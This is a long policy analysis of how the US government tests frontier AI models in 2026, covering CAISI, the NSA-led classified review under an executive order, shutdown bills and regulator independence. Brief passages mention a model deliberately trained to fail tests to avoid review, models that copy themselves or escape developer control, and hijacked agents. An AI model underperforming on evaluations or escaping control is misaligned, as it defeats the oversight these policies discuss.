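Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the reported June order to stop publishing test results. In a June 26 letter to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked only that the White House let the center publish "to the extent possible." He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

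Budd's examples are easy cases because publishing a Chinese model's weaknesses embarrasses no American company, and DeepSeek can test its own models anyway. A detailed report on an American model's hacking ability is riskier, because a criminal could learn from it which safeguards fail, or a foreign government could learn which model is worth stealing. That is a fair reason to withhold certain results, perhaps until the company has fixed the problem. It doesn't explain why CAISI should also withhold general scores or evaluations of Chinese models, which it had published for months without obvious harm.

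Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick why the center had no permanent director, and members of Congress began to ask why its reports had stopped.

Some of the center's work has continued publicly. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 that summer, while the restrictions were apparently in force, so the White House still wanted the center's evaluators to test models, even if it didn't want them to speak publicly. In October Scale AI released the chemistry questions it had developed with the center, and NIST has issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on accidents during training. A copy of NIST's website from August lists a joint exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute, but the entry has no date and may describe older work.

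On November 8, AP wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. The center had not resumed publishing its own evaluation reports by then, and no one has announced that its staff may attend interagency meetings again.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarized a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with Commerce, but a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier. If that is right, they already shared responsibility for the center when it lost its director, its announcement and its permission to publish.

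This matters for company cooperation because the offices that Kratsios and Cairncross run asked OpenAI in June to hold back GPT-5.6. Engineers who once explained a model's weak spots to a measurement agency might now be explaining them to people who report to the officials deciding whether to release it. CAISI could lose the advantage of posing no threat to companies, without gaining any authority of its own.

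### Why industry prefers CAISI

According to Gold, much of the AI industry still wants CAISI to be its main contact for testing and standards because of the center's technical expertise and existing agreements. In May, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI "the right institutional home" for evaluation and measurement science. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

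One charitable explanation for the companies' cooperation is that they respect CAISI's staff of roughly 30. Some of Gold's sources consider CAISI the only agency with the right people for the work. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that the center is essential for tests that only a government can do well, such as checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Because he has left OpenAI, he has less reason to praise the center that tests its models.

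Companies also have a practical reason to prefer CAISI to a security agency: CAISI tells them what it found. Under the June order, the NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers. A company might learn that its model had crossed the threshold but not which tasks had put it there, leaving its engineers to guess what to fix.

A less flattering explanation is that companies like CAISI because it can't stop them from releasing a model. In a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, the trade group praised the center for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis." An opinion article in the Washington Examiner the same month recommended building on CAISI's agreements to guard against AI's dangers without a licensing system, which the writer thought would harm the industry. A company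 can send its model to CAISI, tell customers that the government has tested it, and release it whatever the result.

OpenAI's request for more funding counts somewhat against this explanation, since a company that wanted a weak evaluator would have little reason to lobby for a stronger one. But a well-funded voluntary program might also persuade Congress that a compulsory one is unnecessary. Anthropic's position is stronger evidence against the explanation, because the company has accepted that a statute should let the government block unsafe releases.

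Companies probably prefer CAISI for different reasons. Congress could find out by asking each whether it would still prefer CAISI if the center could demand a model and an official had to act on the findings. Those that said yes would be showing that they respect the evaluators. The others might keep sending models only while the results caused them little trouble. Because the results are confidential, the public might not find out when they stopped.

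## Secret intelligence and the case for the NSA and other security agencies

The CAISI evaluators who test companies' models are skilled, but they don't know which software flaws Russian or Chinese hackers are using now, and the NSA may well know. People who want a security agency to lead the testing think this knowledge matters more than good relations with companies, because it lets testers judge how much a model would add to what attackers can already do.

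### What the security agencies know

The NSA learns about attacks partly by spying on the people who carry them out. Intercepted messages can reveal what tools a foreign hacking unit has, which targets it wants and where it gets stuck. The agency also breaks into foreign networks, and it keeps some zero-days (software flaws the makers haven't discovered) secret for that purpose.

This knowledge helps the NSA judge how much a model's release would add to what hackers can already do, which an ordinary test can't show. Suppose a model finds 100 flaws in a popular web browser that are unknown to its developer. Any competent evaluator can confirm that the flaws are real, but the NSA can also compare them with those that foreign services already use and those in its own collection. If foreign hackers already have most of them, releasing the model would give those hackers little. If the model has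 found in an afternoon what took the NSA's specialists years, its release would give thousands of people an ability that only a few governments had.

How much the NSA knows is secret, so outsiders have to take part of the case for the agency on trust. They got an unusual glimpse in 2017, when hackers published a stolen NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The NSA had reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years. Government officials use a formal process to decide whether to report such flaws to the software's maker or keep them for spying, and the NSA runs the secretariat for that process.

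The Defense Department, the largest government customer for AI models, knows them mainly as a user. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Using a model is a good way to learn whether it fails halfway through a long task, but it doesn't show how much the model would help a terrorist. In May the administration considered having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use, Axios reported in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

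CISA works with defenders, so it can learn who runs old software and how long they take to fix it. A flaw in a water utility's control system is more dangerous if the utility needs six months to install a patch, and CISA is more likely than the NSA to know about the delay. CISA can also give orders to civilian federal agencies. On June 10 it issued a directive that has them rely less on fixed severity scores when deciding which flaws to fix first. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that CISA linked the directive to AI, which speeds up both finding and exploiting flaws.

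### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order combines the NSA's knowledge with CISA's and also involves the Treasury Department. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the three agencies until August 1 to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST).

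The wording on the threshold is unclear. It directs the three agencies to "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. This could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides which models cross it, or both. On any of these readings, the NSA makes the final decision. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. Although NIST, the government's measurement agency, has a say in designing the test, it is not on this list and so is not guaranteed a say in the result.

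The developer of an unreleased model can start the process by asking the government whether the model qualifies. If the NSA director designates it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, so a developer could offer three days and still comply. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory.

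Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be much earlier than the public release that news reports often mention. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organizations in April and announced an expansion to 200 on the day Trump signed the order. Under the order's timetable, the government would have had access to Mythos before any of them.

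The government also helps the developer choose the trusted partners. The order's stated aims are secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure, but Mondaq notes that it contains no criteria for choosing partners. Early access to a model that is good at hacking helps a company find its own flaws before others do. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the arrangement could invite "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

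A separate part of the order gave Treasury 30 days to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep several teams from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. A model that finds thousands of flaws is useful to defenders only if somebody does this work. The order doesn't explain why Treasury leads, though Treasury's ties to the banks are a likely reason. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that Treasury hadn't specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

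Just Security argues that the president gave up little when the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, because he couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it.

Some critics think he created one anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary program became a system of preapproval within weeks, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. The first group leans right and the second left, so the complaint isn't just partisan. But their main evidence is the export controls on Anthropic's models and the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, which came from Commerce and the White House. The NSA's designation doesn't block a release, but it could give officials with other powers a reason to use them.

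### A framework that only participants can see

The order also called for a voluntary framework of detailed rules for sharing models. A White House official said the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House showed companies the final version at a meeting in early August but didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so participants have essentially relied on memory since, Axios reported.

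Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. One source summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean." During the review, the model would stay in a highly secure environment with detailed logs of who used it. Various officials would take part, with no single office in charge.

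The framework leaves out open-weight models, although the order's text contains no such exception. The most capable models are mostly closed, so the gap may be small for now. But the government should arguably want an early look at open models most of all, because nobody can recall one after its release.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but it is less useful for catching dangers that appear earlier, as in July's breach of Hugging Face.

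The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* reported that the White House had given no sign of when it might release it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part. Sam Altman voluntarily disclosed that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive." A week before the CBS report, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption* that federal agencies had been sued over the secrecy.

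The rules were still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). Conner asks whether they stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If they do, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models, and companies would lose evaluators who have found weaknesses in their safeguards. Shorouk News reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick and two White House officials discussed the tests under the June order at a November meeting of the president's task force. The program therefore seems to be continuing, but its rules were apparently still unpublished in early December.

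### The argument for the NSA

The NSA's supporters can argue that the danger from a model's hacking ability depends on what attackers and defenders can already do. Much of the best information about attackers is secret, and the NSA holds a large part of it. An evaluator without that information might set the threshold for calling a model dangerous too low and hold up harmless models, or set it too high and miss dangerous ones. On this argument, the NSA should set the threshold.

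The starting point is sound, but the claim about who holds the information is only partly right. Companies such as Microsoft and Google see many attacks on their customers and publish some of what they learn. They are less likely to know what a foreign intelligence service is holding back for use in a war.

The NSA has a stronger claim to a continuing role in testing models for hacking abilities than Energy has in testing them for nuclear risks, because secret knowledge about hacking goes out of date faster. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for nuclear conversations, and nuclear physics changes slowly. The NSA could perhaps pass on its conclusions in the same way and leave the testing to CAISI, but a list of dangerous hacking abilities could be out of date within weeks, since a zero-day can lose most of its value on the day the software's maker fixes it.

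The NSA doesn't need to run every test for its intelligence to be useful. CAISI could measure what a model can do, and the NSA could compare the results with what it knows about foreign hackers. That knowledge doesn't help much with pathogens or nerve agents, so it doesn't justify making the NSA the lead tester for all dangers.

### What the public and Congress can check

The most obvious objection to having the NSA test models is that nobody outside the program can tell whether its tests are any good. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks or see which organizations are shaping the rules. If a test is poor, the agency could approve a dangerous model and months could pass before anyone noticed. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a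 legal policy institute, argues more broadly that treating model safety as a national security issue pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Defenders of secrecy can answer that attackers would learn from an open benchmark. A realistic hacking test includes a way to break into a realistic network, and a criminal could use a table of scores to choose which model to steal for a particular job. Secrecy also makes the test harder to cheat. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but one trying to avoid review would want a low score and could train its model to fail tasks it had seen in advance.

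This is a good reason to keep the tasks secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not to hide the framework, which the order doesn't classify. A hacker would gain nothing from knowing how long a review takes, which offices join it or how many models the government examined last year. The White House official's explanation, which didn't mention hackers, was only that having unclassified material "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

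The government could also publish tasks once they no longer reveal anything useful, or let a second team with clearances repeat some tests. CAISI kept some questions private in its DeepSeek reports but explained how it chose the tests and calculated the scores. Officials halted CAISI's reports after the June order, so the public lost that source of information just as the classified tests were starting.

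Congress isn't much better informed. The order doesn't require anyone to tell Congress how many models the NSA has reviewed or what it found. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members on such matters, said the order leaves unclear, among other things, what resources the benchmark will have and what role each agency will play in building it. Several senators wrote to the administration for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress.

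One argument for the NSA is that it already answers to Congress's intelligence committees, which by law must be kept informed of intelligence activities. The committees have cleared staff and can read material that NIST's overseers might never see. But testing an American company's product may not count as an intelligence activity. Even if the committees are briefed on the tests, their members usually can't share what they learn with colleagues who are writing AI bills.

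Congress could require an unclassified yearly count of the models reviewed and the designations made, with the details in a classified annex. It already receives other intelligence reports in this form. This requirement would fix much of the problem without moving the tests to another agency.

### An intelligence agency and American companies

ControlAI counts the legal limits on dealings with Americans as a drawback of using the intelligence agencies. These limits matter less than they may seem to, because a company that hands over its model has agreed to the examination. The records that come with the model could be harder to handle, for example if they contain conversations with American users.

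Companies have a more practical reason to hesitate. An evaluator learns where a model's safeguards fail and how to get past them. CAISI uses that knowledge to help the developer fix the weak spots, but the NSA could also use it against foreign organizations that rely on the model. The agency could also have a powerful hacking tool for up to 30 days before software makers can use it on their own products.

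The order addresses some of this by calling for "use" requirements on the government's access, along with rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. A strict rule could forbid the NSA to use an unreleased model in its own operations. Nobody outside the program knows whether the framework contains such a rule, including foreign customers such as a Frankfurt bank deciding whether to buy an American model. American technology companies have reason to take such customers' doubts seriously, because they spent years reassuring foreign buyers after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how the NSA obtained data from the companies.

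The NSA appears able to work openly with industry. Its AI security center, now renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, joined NIST and CISA in publishing the October guidance on accidents during training, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. Because the NSA specializes in defending secrets, it can protect what companies give it better than most of the government can, though it has failed before, as when its Windows tool was stolen.

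The order also gives security officials a part in choosing a company's first customers. The framework is voluntary, so a company could refuse their choices, but it would risk antagonizing a government that recently forced Anthropic to take two models offline. This problem would remain if CAISI helped choose the customers, so public criteria are needed more than a different agency.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

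The NSA director works for the Secretary of Defense, and the order addresses its instructions to the secretary "through" the director. In early 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, was in a public dispute with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the NSA would test. He declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its restrictions on using its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Gold. Tom's Hardware reports that the designation barred defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

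Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court ruled to remove the designation, but a related case was still pending, Gold reported. So while the NSA was helping to set up the testing program, its parent department was a large customer for AI models and was also fighting a leading developer in court.

Either role could distort a test. An official has a reason to find a model dangerous when fighting the company that made it, and a reason to find it safe enough when the army needs it. The dispute also involved a kind of restriction that safety testers usually value. A safety evaluator may consider a model well protected because it refuses to help with surveillance, while a military buyer may consider the same model defective. If the buyer's department runs the tests, companies may wonder which of these views will decide the result.

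There is no public evidence that the dispute has affected an NSA test. The agency has a professional staff, and Anthropic worked closely with the White House even while it was in court. Trump later told Axios that he no longer considered the company a national security threat. Commerce, not the Pentagon, forced Fable and Mythos offline in June, so having NIST, which is part of Commerce, do the testing would not by itself protect a company that fears political punishment.

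Still, the Pentagon has a conflict of interest that NIST doesn't, because it buys AI models for weapons and fights developers in court over how the army may use them. That conflict comes from the department's work, so it would remain under a new secretary. Congress faced a similar problem in 1983, when it created a separate Pentagon office to test weapons because the military services had too much interest in seeing their own purchases pass. The head of that office reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. Lawmakers could give an NSA testing team the same right to report to Congress, although the team would still work for a department with an interest in the results.

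The Pentagon's role is growing. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer and the deputy head of the president's task force, said in November that he was working with companies on rules for reporting incidents, according to Shorouk News. The August framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly. If the new rules require companies to report only to security officials, the public may not learn about the next breach until the victim discloses it.

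### The split inside the administration

Officials disagree about whether to route testing through the NSA. Some favor it, partly because the agency already works with CAISI, according to Gold. Others say only CAISI has the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. Gold's sources also mentioned proposals to move CAISI to another department or into the White House. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the dispute is also about how much of the reviewing the public should see.

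Outsiders can't easily judge the claim about staff. The NSA has thousands of technical employees, far more than CAISI, but it hasn't said how many can evaluate an AI model. Finding flaws in a foreign network and measuring an AI agent's full hacking ability require related but different skills. The NSA could probably train a team faster than CAISI could learn what the NSA knows about foreign hackers, but CAISI's staff are available now and already know the companies.

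The objection about sensitive information is easier to assess. If the NSA classifies a result, a company engineer without a clearance can't read it, and neither can most people who fix software at a hospital or a power company. The agencies would need to write an unclassified version for them, and an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime. December's public statement on cryptography shows that the agencies can write such versions.

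The August framework avoided choosing between the two camps by having various officials review each model. This brings more kinds of expertise to the review, but a company that disagrees with a result may not know whom to call. Administration officials defend spreading the responsibility by pointing out that AI affects many industries. That's true and is a good reason to involve many agencies, but it doesn't rule out putting one in charge.

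### Homeland Security and the power to shut down a model

Homeland Security's separate claim rests more on emergencies than on secret intelligence. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the department order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The department could use this power without testing models before release. Unlike the June order, Representatives Lieu and Moran's bill addresses who acts when a model starts doing damage, whether the model was approved or never reviewed.

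The department has useful experience. CISA talks to the owners of power grids and hospitals every day, so it might learn early that an AI agent was causing trouble, and it could find out which of them depended on the same model for their defense. CISA's directives bind only federal agencies, but the Transportation Security Administration, which is also part of the department, has given orders to private companies. After a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down in 2021, it required pipeline operators to report cyberattacks and name a coordinator the government could reach at any hour.

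Stopping an AI agent would still be new to the Department of Homeland Security. In an ordinary cyberattack, the department helps the victim of an intruder. In a "control incident", as described in the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA, the AI system itself does something significant that nobody told it to do. To decide whether to shut the agent down, the department would need to know whether it had acted on its own, whether a criminal had hijacked it and whether it was likely to do the same thing again. The department would probably need the developer's logs and help from CAISI, which has studied hijacked agents, within hours.

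The bill and the June order also cover different models. Lieu and Moran's bill selects systems by training cost and revenue, which anyone with access to a company's accounts can check. The NSA's threshold is a better measure of danger, at least for hacking, but it is secret. The bill could miss a cheap model with exceptional hacking skills that crosses the NSA's threshold, and cover a popular model with modest skills that doesn't.

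Neither measure would do much about an open model after release. The framework excludes open models, and a shutdown order to the developer wouldn't reach the copies on other people's computers. Homeland Security could at least stop the harm from a closed model by ordering the developer to shut it down. But if the model was also helping hospitals and utilities find security flaws, the order would take it away from the people CISA is supposed to protect. The department would have to judge whether they were safer with or without the model, and it would need someone else's tests to do that well.

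## Independence and the case for a new regulator

Every agency considered so far has other work that could affect how it judges an AI model. Homeland Security would have to weigh a shutdown order against the needs of the hospitals and utilities it protects, while Commerce, Energy and Defense all gain something when American AI companies do well. Advocates of a new regulator want an agency whose only job is to oversee AI. They usually say it would be "independent", a word that people use for three different things:

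- Independence from a mission to promote the industry: the tester isn't also responsible for making American AI succeed.
- Independence from the president: the White House can't bury a result or dismiss the person who found it.
- Independence from the companies: the tester doesn't need their goodwill for access, money or its employees' next jobs.

A tester can be independent of the president, the companies it examines, or a promotional mission without being independent of all three. Private auditors, for example, don't answer to the president, but the companies they examine often pay them. A new regulator would have no promotional mission if Congress wrote its duties carefully, but being new wouldn't protect it from pressure by the president or the companies.

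### Who gains when AI companies succeed

Of the candidate agencies, Commerce has the clearest duty to promote business. Its primary mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities." Transformer reports that this worries some House members because growth and safety can conflict. For example, a secretary who wants American models to sell well abroad has a reason to dislike a report on the models' weaknesses.

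In June 2026, Commerce forced Anthropic to take two models offline over a bypass of disputed importance. That complicates this argument, because one would not expect such action from a department devoted to the industry's growth. A mission to promote AI companies may make a department lenient toward the industry as a whole without protecting a company that has fallen out of favor.

The bill that would write CAISI into law could bring the conflict inside CAISI itself. The text the House Science Committee (2026) considered in June lists both work on security risks and support for continued American leadership in AI research and development. An evaluator with both duties might be unsure whether an embarrassing test result counts as a success or a failure.

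Energy partners with the AI companies through the Genesis Mission and uses their models in its research. If its evaluators found one of those models dangerous, the department might have to stop using it. Defense is a customer of the companies, and its dispute with Anthropic showed that it may dislike a restriction that a safety tester would welcome.

Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, have less to gain from AI's success. In September 2026, senators proposed having the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies, according to Semafor's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). But leaders can bring a promotional outlook to an agency that has no promotional mission. Trump's FTC appointees have described their agenda as "much more in favor of innovation," according to FedScoop's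 *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts*.

### How Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known American case of an agency that both promoted and regulated a dangerous technology. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission to encourage the new industry, license its reactors and protect the public from them. The commission paid for research and helped utilities build the first plants. In 1961 it separated its regulatory staff from the staff that developed reactors, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both.

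As reactors grew larger, engineers began to worry about what would happen if a main cooling pipe burst. Each plant had an emergency system to flood the core with water before it melted, but in small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, much of the water never reached the model core. The commission issued interim rules and held hearings on them from early 1972 into 1973. Some experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were strict enough. The division that developed reactors also controlled the money for safety research, so the people who most wanted reactors built could decide which dangers to study.

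Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another new agency took over weapons and energy research. Fear of accidents was one motive, but after the oil embargo of 1973 the White House also wanted an agency that could concentrate on developing new sources of energy.

The agency that received the weapons and research work became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Energy therefore inherited the work that Congress had separated from regulation, which makes it an odd choice to decide whether companies may deploy AI models. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give it part of that power by barring developers from deploying models unless they took part in its tests. The precedent doesn't count against NNSA testing AI models for nuclear risks, however, because weapons scientists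 gain nothing when a chatbot explains how to build a bomb.

Commerce already helps American companies sell abroad while its Bureau of Industry and Security decides what they may export. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department would also regulate AI developers and issue stop orders. Its regulators and promoters would work in separate offices under one boss, much like the Atomic Energy Commission's staff after 1961, an arrangement that Congress eventually decided wasn't enough.

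The analogy fails on staffing. The government had invented nuclear power and employed many of its experts, so in 1974 Congress could divide an existing workforce. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, about three months after President Ford signed the law, largely with regulators who had worked for the Atomic Energy Commission. Private companies developed frontier AI models and employ most of the people who understand them. CAISI, the obvious source of staff for a new agency, has about 30 employees.

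Reactors also stay in use much longer than AI models. A regulator could spend years reviewing a reactor that would then run for 40 more. A company may replace an AI model within months, so a slow review could finish after customers had moved on to its successor.

The split also left the other two kinds of independence unsettled. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of the regulator's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, although the law allowed dismissal only for cause.

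Congress has also removed an agency's promotional duty without creating a new agency. Until 1996, the Federal Aviation Administration was responsible for promoting air travel as well as keeping it safe. Congress dropped the promotional duty that year, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. It could do something similar for CAISI by making accurate measurement the center's only duty and striking the language on American leadership from the bill. That would be much cheaper than creating a new regulator, but the center would still work for the commerce secretary, whose job is to promote economic growth.

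### The proposals for a new body

A new regulator became a mainstream idea after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which the agency would regulate, proposed one to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. He said Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI development above a certain level of capability. He also wanted the government to set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check whether companies met the standards.

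Altman later moved away from the idea. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. He had a commercial interest in the question both times, so neither statement is strong evidence about what would work.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the 2023 hearing, published a framework that September calling for an independent oversight body. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk settings such as facial recognition would have to register with the body and get a license. To keep a license, they would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The body could audit companies and would work with other enforcers, such as state attorneys general. The senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest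 rules for its staff because they expected companies to try to hire the regulators.

Two years later the same senators put their evaluation program in the Department of Energy and dropped both the license and the new agency. Under their 2025 bill, Energy's proposal for permanent oversight could still recommend a new agency, but the department would then be advising Congress to take away one of its own programs, which departments seldom do.

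On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence, the most powerful new body in any current bill. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the definition covers both systems that exceed human cognitive ability and systems capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced permitted systems until the department had written safety rules, after which each system would need federal approval before deployment.

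The department could also inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorization to operate, and some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time.

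The department in the Sanders-Casar bill would have no industry to promote, but its secretary would sit in the president's cabinet. In the autumn of 2026, Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". A secretary who agreed with him could approve every model, and the bill's powers would then achieve very little. The same department could stop the industry under a president who feared AI.

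Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The bill would rely on the courts instead of creating a new agency. According to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if a judge approved and there was an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Evaluators working under Commerce would assess the risk, and only Commerce could take the case to court.

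Federal judges serve for life, so a president couldn't fire one over a ruling. That independence would have protected Anthropic in June 2026, when Commerce didn't need anyone's permission to act. But a judge can't act unless Commerce goes to court, so a president who wanted dangerous models left alone would only have to tell the secretary to do nothing. Truthout also points out that AI companies might pay the evaluators, which would create a conflict of interest. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

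### What the Supreme Court decided about dismissals

For most of the last century, Congress's standard way to protect a regulator from the president was to put several commissioners in charge, give them fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for specified reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for most regulators on June 29, 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

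The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. FTC commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump accused neither commissioner of any of these. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

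Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. In his view, officials who carry out the laws use the president's power on his behalf, so he must be free to dismiss them if voters are to hold him responsible for what they do. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal on the theory that the agency's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The Court overruled what remained of that decision, reasoning that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties.

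He classed three kinds of FTC work as executive: writing rules with the force of law, investigating businesses and deciding cases against them, and suing in federal court. An AI regulator with licensing power would do all three. It would write the conditions for a license, decide whether a company had met them, and go to court against any company that released a model without one. Congress can still create such an agency, but it almost certainly can't stop the president from firing its leaders.

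The ruling has limits. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which goes back to the first national banks. An AI regulator has no comparable history. Roberts also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he cited an earlier decision that treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as ones that could aid lawmaking.

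Congress could create its own office to test models without regulating them, along the lines of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. The president can't dismiss the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. A similar AI office could examine models that are already on sale or that companies chose to share, then report to Congress and the public. It would have more trouble if a company refused to share a model, because forcing the company to comply could count as enforcing the law. Congress might have to issue a subpoena itself. The executive branch would also decide how many nuclear and intelligence secrets to share with the office.

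Such an office would depend on Congress instead of the president. Roberts makes this point about independent agencies in general, and the history of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment supports it. That office wrote respected studies for members of Congress for more than 20 years, until a new majority closed it in 1995 by cutting off its funding.

### What a statute can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several tools Congress still has. Congress can require Senate confirmation for an agency's leaders, set a quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present for a decision) or require more than a simple majority for important decisions. It can also regulate how an agency works, for example by requiring it to publish a draft rule and take comments.

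A quorum requirement gives an AI regulator some protection from the president if companies need a license before release, but it could make the agency easier to shut down if models are legal until the agency stops them. Under licensing, a president who fires enough commissioners to break the quorum halts all releases, and companies will press him to appoint replacements. If the agency only issues stop orders, he can disable it with the same firings and leave the seats empty.

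The ruling may leave Congress more room to protect an evaluator who works far below the president. The Court didn't decide whether Congress can limit the dismissal of "inferior officers", who work under another official such as a cabinet secretary. Before *Slaughter*, the Court had accepted such limits for some officers with narrow duties and no power to make policy. The director of a center that only measures models might fit that description, but the head of a licensing agency wouldn't. A small office inside Commerce could therefore have better legal protection than a new commission. The law is unsettled, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants.

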